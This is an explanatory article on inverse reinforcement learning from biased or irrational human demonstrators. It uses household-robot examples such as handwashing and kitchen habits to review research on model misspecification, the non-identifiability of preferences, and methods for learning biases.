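Evidence can leave a robot worse off than no evidence, as the handwashing example shows. Suppose the robot starts out undecided between rewards of −1.59 and +1.73, assumes that nobody forgets, and sees two washes in ten occasions. Bayes' rule then gives odds of about 35,000 to 1 that people dislike washing. If people actually like washing but were forgetting, the robot's log loss is about 10.5, compared with 0.69 for a robot that had watched nobody.

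Chan and colleagues give a similar example on a small grid with two rewards. A myopic person heads for the nearby reward because the better one lies beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann chooser would do so only if the nearby reward were nearly as good, so a robot that assumes Boltzmann choice wrongly infers that the two are close in value. In a kitchen, a robot could make the same error about someone who leaves a pan to soak in cold water because they are thinking about the next two minutes, not tomorrow's scrubbing.

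The model doesn't have to be perfect, however. In many of their tests, a robot that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. This was true even when the robot confused two kinds of myopia. In the handwashing example, a robot that assumes people forget 70% of the time when the real figure is 80% infers a reward of +0.27, which is too low, but it still washes. If it assumes 60%, it infers −0.30 and doesn't wash. A rough model of forgetting is therefore useful here only if the estimate is above 66%, where the inferred reward becomes positive.

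### How a bias can make behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues also found that a robot with the correct model could often learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. In the random worlds, given 30 steps of behaviour, every type of irrationality except the uneven weighing of losses and gains had at least one setting that taught the robot more than perfect rationality did. The robot learned most from optimism, followed by a distorted sense of control and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

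Random errors can show a robot how strongly someone wants something, because perfectly rational people with different wants often do the same thing. Suppose the robot knows that someone prefers washing their hands to not washing, but must learn how strongly to decide whether to wash first or rescue a pan that is about to burn. A perfect planner washes every time, whether the reward is 1 or 3, so the robot can't tell which it is. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 washes 73% of the time if the reward is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the robot can tell the two rewards apart after enough occasions.

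Chan and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much knowing a person's policy reduces uncertainty about their reward. They prove that in some simple worlds, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely.

The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. The driver wanted to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and how much they cared about keeping up their speed had four possible settings. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under every setting, and the robot's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 it would get by guessing among the four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver reduced the log loss to 0.690, about what the robot would get by narrowing four possibilities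 to two. With a driver who planned five steps ahead, the log loss was 0.824.

A household robot can't count on the same benefit from forgetfulness. Myopia was informative because its effect depended on what the driver wanted. In the handwashing example, people forget 80% of the time regardless of what they want, so those occasions carry no information about their preferences. If they mostly forgot steps they cared little about, their omissions would be informative, but the robot would have to know that they forgot this way. Chan and colleagues say that a robot needs a precise model of irrationality to benefit from it. Their robots had one because the researchers had programmed the simulated people themselves.

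### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which departures from a standard model of human behavior lead a robot to infer the wrong reward. They assumed unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

If a robot needs to know only which behaviour is best, the Boltzmann model is provably safe as long as, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every other action at least occasionally. The exact frequencies don't matter. If the man in the rented flat usually pours milk without spilling it, the robot will correctly infer that he prefers dry counters, even if his spills don't follow the Boltzmann formula.

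The guarantee fails if the best action is not the most common one. People with a reward of +1.73 for washing would wash on 85% of occasions if they never forgot. They could forget on up to 41% of occasions and still wash more often than not, so the robot would infer the correct sign for the reward. If they forget on 80% of occasions, not washing is the most common behaviour, and the robot infers that they prefer it. A strong habit has the same effect. The robot would infer that the man wants the cups in the left-hand cupboard, even in the rented flat.

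Sometimes the robot also needs to rank the alternatives. If its gripper has to stay dry, for example, it must decide whether wiping off the raw sausage is better than carrying on. Skalse and Abate prove that a robot using the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to get the full ranking of policies right only if the model has no error other than a wrong β. If the robot instead models people as perfectly rational, any error in that model removes the guarantee, even if the robot needs only the best policy.

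A wrong β is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same result for a closely related model, in which a robot that misjudges how random the demonstrator is still infers the true reward multiplied by a positive number. In the handwashing example, r = −1.59/β, so β = 0.5 gives −3.17 and β = 5 gives −0.32. Every positive β gives a negative reward, so adjusting β can't correct for forgetting.

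### How accurate does the model have to be?

Forgetting 80% of the time is a large departure from the Boltzmann model, which predicts that people with a reward of +1.73 would wash on 85% of occasions, when they actually wash on 17%. Researchers can build better models, but none will be perfect. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. So it matters a good deal whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

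Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the robot's model of a person can lead to a large error in the reward it infers. Their proof covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a tap to any position. For any assumed model and any set of recordings, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

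The proof by Hong and colleagues places the bias exactly where the data is. Suppose the robot sees someone open a tap fully and infers that they like a strong flow. The person might prefer a trickle but greatly overrate a tiny range of positions around fully open. Because the range is so small, their overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions, but the one recorded action happens to fall inside it. Hong and colleagues regard this as contrived, and it is hard to think of a human bias that would single out the recorded actions in this way.

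Under two further conditions, they prove a reassuring result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving it halves the limit on the error in the reward. This limit assumes that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best and that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, the second condition means that if you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which the constant c measures. The second condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises and then becomes attractive again.

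Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation task can break the log-concavity condition. Forgetting breaks it too. As the reward for washing rises, a forgetful person skips washing less often, but still at least 80% of the time. The curve for skipping falls and then levels off, which a curve that always bends downwards can't do. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the person in the handwashing example, however much data the robot has.

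For two other biases, misjudging how the world responds to one's actions and being too short-sighted, Hong and colleagues prove that the error in the model is at most proportional to the size of the misjudgement. But the multiplier can be very large. For misjudged responses, it includes 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. With γ = 0.98, the value in their grid experiments, this term alone is 2,500. The limit is therefore loose for long tasks, and evidence that errors stay small in practice has to come from experiments.

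Hong and colleagues ran these experiments on three grids with lava to avoid and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In both settings, larger errors in the robot's model of the person went with larger errors in the inferred reward, with no sudden jumps. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A robot that assumed near-perfect play got wrong where they were trying to land. As the researchers moved the robot's model towards the players' real behaviour, its estimate of the landing target improved steadily.

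This is encouraging for teleoperation, where operators also struggle with unfamiliar controls. But the robot had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, and the researchers could improve its model because they already had a model of the players' behavior. The players' mistakes also came from clumsiness rather than forgetfulness.

### A less hopeful analysis

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to both conditions that Hong and colleagues rely on. In most real problems, many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, and Hong and colleagues don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by subtracting one set of reward numbers from another. Rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for washing are very close, but a robot that maximises the first always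 washes, while one that maximises the second never does.

They use a different distance, called STARC, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a good result by this measure after even a tiny change in behaviour. For some reward functions, such a change will nearly reverse the inferred ranking.

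When a person barely cares whether they wash, a few chance events can reverse the robot's conclusion about what they prefer. With β = 1, the robot infers a reward of +0.004 if the person washes on 50.1% of occasions and −0.004 if they wash on 49.9%. The person loses little by their own standards if the robot gets this wrong, which makes the error less worrying.

Skalse and Abate prove similar results for small errors in the discount factor and in what the robot assumes the person believes about how the world responds. If either is wrong by any amount, the robot can end up ranking policies in an order unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person discounts by 0.99 per step and the robot assumes 0.98. The robot can take any reward function that fits the data and, for certain states, add a bonus of nearly 1,000 for entering the state and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. At a discount factor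 of 0.98 the bonus and penalty cancel, so the new reward function fits the data just as well. At 0.99 they differ by about 10 per step, which could easily outweigh the reward for a clean counter.

Hardly anyone wants anything like this from a kitchen. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, where a single odd reward function is enough to break a guarantee, and that limiting the robot to plausible reward functions might avoid some of the problems. The designer would then have to know which reward functions are plausible and be sure that the true one is among them. This seems feasible for dry counters and unbroken plates. The limit doesn't help with handwashing, because −1.59 and +1.73 are both plausible.

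The two groups' results are compatible. Hong and colleagues show that errors can stay proportionate when the demonstrator's biases meet certain conditions, while Skalse and Abate show that this is not guaranteed in general. A designer who wants to rely on Hong and colleagues' result has to check those conditions, which at least one bias, forgetting, does not meet.

### Why it is safer to underestimate β

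Designers often have to choose β without knowing how reliable their demonstrators are. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of a poor choice. They simulated demonstrators on small grids with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour. For each demonstrator, they trained a learner with each of the four values and checked how much probability it gave to the best action. They repeated this 30 times, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations.

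With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable (a lower β) than they were. With more demonstrations, using the correct β mattered more. Overall, slightly underestimating β appeared safer than overestimating it, plausibly because a low β makes each action weaker evidence, so a learner that has seen only one or two demonstrations doesn't infer too much from a stray movement.

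This advice is useful for a household robot that learns from five demonstrations, but it offers little protection against a systematic bias. The simulated demonstrators differed only in β, and none of them forgot steps or followed habits. In the handwashing example, the robot that saw two washes in ten occasions reached odds of 35,000 to 1 that people dislike washing. If it assumes β = 0.5 instead of 1, with the same two candidate rewards, the odds fall to about 170 to 1. They still favour the wrong answer, and ten more occasions like the first ten raise them to about 28,000 to 1. Halving β only doubles the number of occasions needed to mislead the robot, and companies are collecting millions of household recordings.

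## Can behaviour alone separate a bias from a goal?

No choice of β corrects for forgetting, so the robot needs a better model of the planner, the process that turns what people want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the robot can't learn this model from recordings of behaviour alone. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The ambiguity in the handwashing example, where several rewards fitted the same 17%, therefore didn't arise only because the problem was very small.

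### The proof

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann give the robot a correct model of how the kitchen works, along with the person's entire policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, including those that never come up. More watching can't help, because the robot already predicts every action correctly. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

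Call the policy π, the reward function R and the planner p. A planner takes in a reward function and gives out a policy, so a split fits the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π

The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. This planner describes someone who would act the same way whatever they wanted, which is an odd thing to believe about a person, but no recording of their behaviour could rule it out.

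The proof assumes that the person always does the same thing in the same situation. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds because a "situation" can include everything that happened earlier, and the result also covers behaviour that looks random.

Three of the possible splits are especially simple, and two moments from the breakfast in the rented flat illustrate them. The man could wash his hands after touching raw sausage, but he carries on cooking. He could pour the milk onto the floor, but he pours it into the bowl.

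- A perfect planner with the apparent reward. Every action he takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. A planner that always picks the highest reward will then do exactly what he does.
- A perfectly perverse planner with the opposite reward. Every action he takes has a reward of −1 and every other action has a reward of 0. A planner that always picks the lowest reward will also do exactly what he does.
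- A fixed reflex with no reward. Every action has a reward of 0, and the planner gives out his policy regardless.

Most people would prefer a fourth split that fits the same behaviour, in which he wants clean hands and a dry floor but forgets to wash. The splits lead to different behaviour only when a robot takes the reward from one of them and tries to maximise it.

| How the robot explains the man's behaviour | After touching raw sausage, the robot | With the milk, the robot |
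|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, apparent reward | Carries on cooking | Pours it into the bowl |
| Perverse planner, opposite reward | Washes its gripper | Pours it onto the floor |
| Fixed reflex, no reward | Does anything | Does anything |
| Forgetful planner, sensible reward | Washes its gripper | Pours it into the bowl |

The reversal works for any split of a policy π into a planner p and a reward function R. Let −p be the planner that produces, for any reward function, the policy p would produce for its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Every reasonable account of a person therefore has an opposite that fits their behaviour equally well, in which they hate everything they seem to like and reliably fail to avoid it.

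Armstrong and Mindermann also quantify the damage in terms of regret, the difference between the best total reward available and the total the robot obtains. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever a robot does, there is a reward function consistent with everything it has seen for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

### Why more kitchens don't settle it

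Researchers had long known that IRL has more than one answer, but this older ambiguity is milder. Some of it is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 5 to each leaves a person's preferences unchanged. Some comes from observing too little behaviour. If a man keeps his mugs in a cupboard that is both near the sink and at eye level, the robot can't tell which feature he cares about. It could find out by watching him in a kitchen where one cupboard is near the sink and a different one is at eye level, provided he acts optimally in both kitchens.

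That proviso is necessary. If the planner is unknown, the man might act from preference in one kitchen and from reflex in the other, or act against his own preferences in both. Filming him in several kitchens, as suggested earlier, would show that he reaches to the left of the sink wherever he is. But the robot can classify this as a habit only by assuming that he wants cups to go where their owner will look for them, because a man who loved left-hand cupboards would behave the same way.

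Even a known planner leaves some freedom. Economists have worked on this for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list it as a basic problem that the two fields share, although both assume that people are rational. The equations in Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, show how much freedom there is. For a Boltzmann-type chooser with β = 1, they rearrange to

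reward(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next state)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, γ is the discount factor, and V is any list of numbers, one for each state. Each choice of V gives a different reward function, but all of them predict the same behaviour. As long as the kitchen works the same way, they also rank policies in the same order, because the V terms cancel out, as the bonus and penalty did earlier at a discount factor of 0.98. In that case, a robot that picks the wrong V will still clean the counter.

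To get a single answer, economists usually fix the reward for one action in every state. The handwashing calculation did this by setting the reward for not washing at 0, and its answer was wrong if people forget. This can happen with any behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the Boltzmann-type model can explain any policy that gives every action some probability, and that fixing a reference point then selects exactly one reward. If the person doesn't decide in the way the model assumes, that reward need not be theirs. Removing the old ambiguity therefore doesn't remove the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

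This ambiguity arises even between two commonly used models, which Kang proves are equivalent. Economists attribute a person's inconsistent choices to passing wants that the observer can't see, while IRL researchers attribute them to randomness in choosing. With matching settings, the two models give the same probabilities for everything a person might do, so no dataset could favour one over the other. Suppose a woman uses a coaster on 73% of mornings. If she wants something slightly different on the other mornings, a helpful robot would leave her cup where it is, but if she is choosing carelessly, it would slide a coaster underneath.

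False beliefs add a further unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied AI agents under assumptions that favour the observer. The observer sees each decision and how good its outcome was, and the agent is optimal and knows exactly what its decisions do in familiar surroundings. In one of their examples, an AI system chooses treatments for patients. Two internal models of the disease match every observation, so the observer cannot tell which one the system uses, yet they favour opposite treatments for patients whose blood pressure has been fixed by another drug. A robot has the same difficulty predicting what someone would want in a kitchen with a different cooker.

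### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that a robot cannot rule out a perverse planner by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the data equally well. In the published reviews of an earlier draft for NeurIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, one reviewer objected that the impossibility theorem largely repeated the result by Everitt and colleagues, and advised emphasising simplicity instead.

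Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

1. Anyone who has a program for a split can get the person's policy by running the planner on the reward function, which takes only a little extra code. No split can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has a program for the policy can build the perfect-planner split with a few more lines: "the reward is 1 if the policy does this and 0 if not" and "pick the highest reward". The perverse planner and the reflex are just as easy to build. All three are therefore close to the simplest splits possible.
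3. Turning any split into its mirror image takes two minus signs. The sensible split and its reverse are therefore about equally simple.

What counts as "a few lines" depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible split has a one-character name, and choosing the simplest split would then select it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that basic operations, such as picking the highest number in a list, are short to write. The NeurIPS reviewer wanted an upper limit on the length of these operations, because if they can be long, many splits count as "close to the simplest" and the result means less.

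These steps show that the silly splits are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible split is more complex, because it has to record how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Their judgements differ between cultures, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions.

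This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that the sensible split is complicated, but the policy is complicated too, since a human brain produces it. The shortest description of what the man does might be one that states what he wants and what he tends to forget. Even then, the mirror image would be only two minus signs longer, so a preference for simplicity would hardly count against it.

Other similar rules have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three silly splits, but a robot could still satisfy that rule by assuming the man acts on reflex in half of all situations and plans perfectly in the other half.

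### Normative assumptions

People make these judgements all the time. Most people watching the man leave the pan on the heat would conclude that he forgot it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about one another's likely rewards, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of behaviour could establish. They call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot by themselves tell you what ought to be.

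The Boltzmann model already includes the normative assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This can be a very good assumption. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Drivers mostly take sensible routes, so treating their choices as roughly right does little harm. A designer can also add a particular bias, such as forgetting, to the model by hand.

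Evidence about how someone decides, as opposed to what they do, might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and must call or fold against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that his cards are probably worse, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. These goals are opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, which nobody can do with the man's brain while he cooks. Even with the code, they would have to trust that a variable labelled "cards" refers to cards.

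Robots may still be able to learn what people want, but the theorem shows that they need some assumption from outside the recordings. Researchers have tried to find assumptions weaker than a complete description of the person's biases.

### Learning how someone plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. If the man underestimates how long eggs take, he probably underestimates how long sausages take too. This assumption rules out some strange planners, but not the mirror image, a person who acts against his own goals in every task. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

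Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When the rewards are known, the training software adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's. It then freezes the network and adjusts the reward in each new task until the policies match again. When no rewards are known, the software first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator.

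Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. They gave the demonstrators five biases:

- a naive procrastinator, who overvalues immediate rewards, doesn't see the temptation coming, and stops at a small reward on the way to a large one;
- a sophisticated procrastinator, who does see it coming and takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it;
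- a myopic planner, who sees only the rewards nearby;
- an overconfident planner, who expects moves to go as intended and walks too close to hazards;
- an underconfident planner, who makes needlessly long detours.

The demonstrators also included an optimal one and a noisy version of each of the six. The robot had 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The score was the reward a robot would get by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

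| What the robot assumed about the planner | Average score over the 12 demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the demonstrator's planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed because a neural network only approximates planning. When they used an exact planning calculation and an optimal demonstrator instead, the robot scored 98.1%, compared with 86% to 89% for the networks. They concluded that the neural planner's errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

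Their full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. Although the exact calculation also beat the learned planners on all five biases when the demonstrators had no added noise, it scored below 9% on the noisy versions of the optimal and overconfident demonstrators. Its average over all 12 demonstrators was 71.9%. An exact planner is better when its assumptions are nearly right, but it can be far worse when they aren't. Neural networks have improved a lot since 2019, so approximation may hurt performance less now.

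The 2.6% in the last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. Without a near-optimal starting point, the software could settle on any split between bias and goal that fitted the behaviour. This version predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids more accurately than any other, at 72.4% compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner, but it had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. A company that selects its robot models by how well they predict human video therefore can't treat good predictions as evidence that a model has learned people's goals.

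### Pooling several people

If biases differ from person to person, a robot might find the goal by looking at what people have in common. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this with a method called IRLEED. It assumes that everybody shares one true reward, r, but that each person i acts on a distorted version of it, r + bᵢ, with their own rationality coefficient, βᵢ. For a single choice, the model is

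P(person i chooses an option) ∝ exp(βᵢ × (r + bᵢ))

The software estimates the shared reward r, every bᵢ and every βᵢ together. A person with a high βᵢ has more influence on the estimate of r because their choices are less random. Ordinary IRL treats all the recordings as the work of one expert, and Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the resulting policy can do no better than the average demonstrator.

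On small grids with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more on average than those from ordinary IRL. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, the demonstrators were both biased and imprecise. A policy trained with IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while the same learning method without the personal terms scored only 0.68 times as much. The one test with human data used recordings of people playing two Atari games, mixed with play by a trained program. IRLEED scored 17% more there than the method without personal terms, but part of what it had to correct was technical, because the human recordings came from screenshots with different colours and timing.

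These scores measure how well the policies performed. Outside the grids, Beliaev and Pedarsani did not check whether IRLEED had recovered the true reward, and they can't guarantee that it will, because many other rewards fit equally well. Each person's behaviour depends only on the sum of the shared reward and their own distortion, r + bᵢ, so the software could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behaviour entirely by their distortions. To prevent this, they penalise large distortions, which amounts to a normative assumption that people are mostly right.

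### Keeping every reward that fits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a tolerance for each demonstrator, the most that this person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. They don't describe how people make errors. The robot keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their tolerances. Adding a person can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

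None of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible rewards can still narrow to those under which the truly best behaviour is nearly optimal, as long as every badly wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's behaviour.

They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, shortcuts that a person has to know about to use. Each demonstrator knew only one. With one demonstrator, the ideal route under the reward the robot chose fell 0.389 short of the best possible. With 20 demonstrators, who between them knew every portal, the shortfall was 0.043. With a Boltzmann-type method, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method kept favouring what most demonstrators did. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a language model on arithmetic with five demonstrators who could each use only one of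 five tools.

This approach suits a family in which one person knows how to descale the kettle and another knows which pans can't go in the dishwasher. Its weak point is the tolerances, because the guarantees hold only if each one is large enough not to rule out the true reward. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with lenient ones and tightening them while checking the results. In a kitchen, someone would still have to decide what counts as a good result.

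### Which assumptions a household can supply

Some household tasks have agreed goals, such as putting 12 plates in a particular cupboard. But Shah and colleagues' method needs the whole reward function, including how much a chipped plate matters compared with a slow job, and few families could write that down. It also needs the bias to carry over from one task to another. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, and watching someone stack plates is unlikely to reveal how often they forget to wash their hands. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah called the version with known rewards unrealistic in practice, though useful for intuition.

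A company that hires demonstrators could better separate biases from goals by setting the goals itself. It could tell people that hygiene matters and then record how often they wash. But the instruction would also remind them to wash, so they would probably forget less often than they do at home. A robot that assumed this lower rate of forgetting when interpreting home recordings could still conclude that people dislike washing.

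Assuming that demonstrators act near-optimally requires nothing from the household, and it is reasonable for pouring, carrying and folding, where most attempts succeed. The assumption is least reliable for steps that people usually skip.

A family might provide three or four demonstrators, and a company can provide thousands if it records who made each video. With several demonstrators, IRLEED should handle personal quirks well, such as one person's habit of slamming the fridge. But it treats every personal difference as a distortion of one shared reward. If one family member scrubs the chopping board twice because they have a nut allergy, IRLEED will class the second scrub as their bias, and the robot will learn to leave it out.

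Pooling demonstrators fails when they all have the same bias. In their grid tests, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the biases at random around an average of zero, so the demonstrators' errors tended to cancel. Suppose instead that three people all forget to wash their hands, and that their behaviour implies rewards for washing of −1.8, −1.6 and −1.4. IRLEED can explain this with a shared reward of −1.6 and personal distortions of −0.2, 0 and +0.2. A shared reward of +1.7 with distortions of −3.5, −3.3 and −3.1 fits equally well. Because IRLEED penalises large distortions, it chooses −1.6, which makes the shared bias part of the inferred goal.

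The method of Kim and colleagues fails differently. Suppose the rewards for washing and for carrying on can't be negative and must add up to 1, as their normalisation requires, and let d be the reward for washing minus the reward for carrying on. If a person washes on 17% of occasions, their shortfall is 0.83 × d when washing is better and 0.17 × (−d) when carrying on is better. If the robot tolerates a shortfall of up to 0.1, it keeps values of d from about −0.59 to +0.12. If the true value is +0.8, this range excludes it. To keep +0.8, the tolerance must be at least 0.66, and the robot then keeps everything from −1 to +0.8, a range that includes the true value but is too wide to be of much use. Observing a thousand more people who wash 17% of the time would not change the set if the tolerance stayed the same.

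One careful woman could change this. If she washes on 95% of occasions and is given a tolerance of 0.1, the set shrinks to between about −0.11 and +0.8. A robot minimising its worst possible loss would now wash, since it could lose at most 0.11 by washing and 0.8 by carrying on. But the tolerance of 0.1 doesn't come from watching her. If the robot allowed her the same 0.66 as everyone else, it would keep values down to about −0.7. It could then lose nearly as much by washing as by carrying on, so her example would do little to help it choose unless someone who knew about raw meat had told it which cooks to trust.

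## How does inference work when the bias is written into the model?

A designer who can't tell a robot which cooks to trust may still know something about how cooks go wrong. Shah and colleagues' software had to learn an unknown bias from examples. Other researchers write the bias into the planner themselves and leave only its strength for the software to estimate. The recipe is much the same for every bias:

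1. Write a planner that contains an adjustable number, b, for the strength of the bias, such as how often a person forgets.
2. For each combination of a reward function R and a bias strength b, calculate how probable the recorded behaviour would be.
3. Multiply the result by how plausible that R and that b seemed beforehand.

In symbols,

P(R, b | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

Adding up the results over every value of b gives the probability of each reward function. The robot can therefore be fairly sure what someone wants while remaining unsure how biased they are.

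The recipe alone can't settle the handwashing example, where disliking washing fitted the data as well as liking it but forgetting 80% of the time. The robot needs a situation that changes the bias but not the reward. Suppose people normally wash on two occasions out of ten, but on eight out of ten when a note above the sink reminds them. If they dislike washing and never forget, the note should make no difference. If they like washing but forget, and the note stops them forgetting, they should wash 85% of the time when they see it. The forgetful explanation now fits about 13,000 times better. This conclusion assumes that the note only affects people's memory. People might behave the same way if the note made them feel watched.

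### Temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) applied the recipe to people who give in to temptation or hold false beliefs. Its planner uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so a person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the same person would rather wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

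As with Shah and colleagues' simulated procrastinators, a naive planner doesn't foresee this change of mind and a sophisticated one does. In the main example, people walk across a small grid to find lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop.

As an invented example, let k be 1, a donut be worth 5 and a café lunch be worth 10. The café is 8 steps away by the short route, which passes a donut shop 2 steps before the end, and 10 steps away by the long route. Another branch of the donut shop is 5 steps from the start. When Alice sets out, the café by the short route has a discounted value of 10/9, or 1.11, and a donut at the nearer branch has 5/6, or 0.83, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the donut shop on the way, a donut has its full value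 of 5 and the café has 10/3, or 3.33, so she goes in. Beth knows that she would stop for a donut on the short route. The café by the long route has a discounted value of 10/11, or 0.91, which is still more than that of a donut at the nearer branch, so she takes the long route.

The robot can infer Alice's preferences from her odd path. She would have gone to the nearer branch if she had only wanted a donut, and she would have reached the café if she had wanted it and felt no temptation. With these distances and k = 1, a naive planner who chooses with little randomness would take her path only if the café were worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as a donut. Evans and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their software, finding that either Alice chooses very randomly, or she is naive and values the café more than a donut, but not by much.

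The model can also include false beliefs. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have set out for noodles, found the door locked and settled for the café. Her route is evidence that she likes noodles only if she thought the shop was open. The software considers together what each place is worth to her, what she believes, how strongly she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how randomly she chooses.

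Evans and colleagues compared the software's conclusions with people's. When 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the café before, they gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. Their three most common types of explanation matched the software's top three, and in both cases false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In a third test, the walker chose donuts twice and the café once. Under a model without temptation, these choices imply a preference for donuts, but the software gave a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed.

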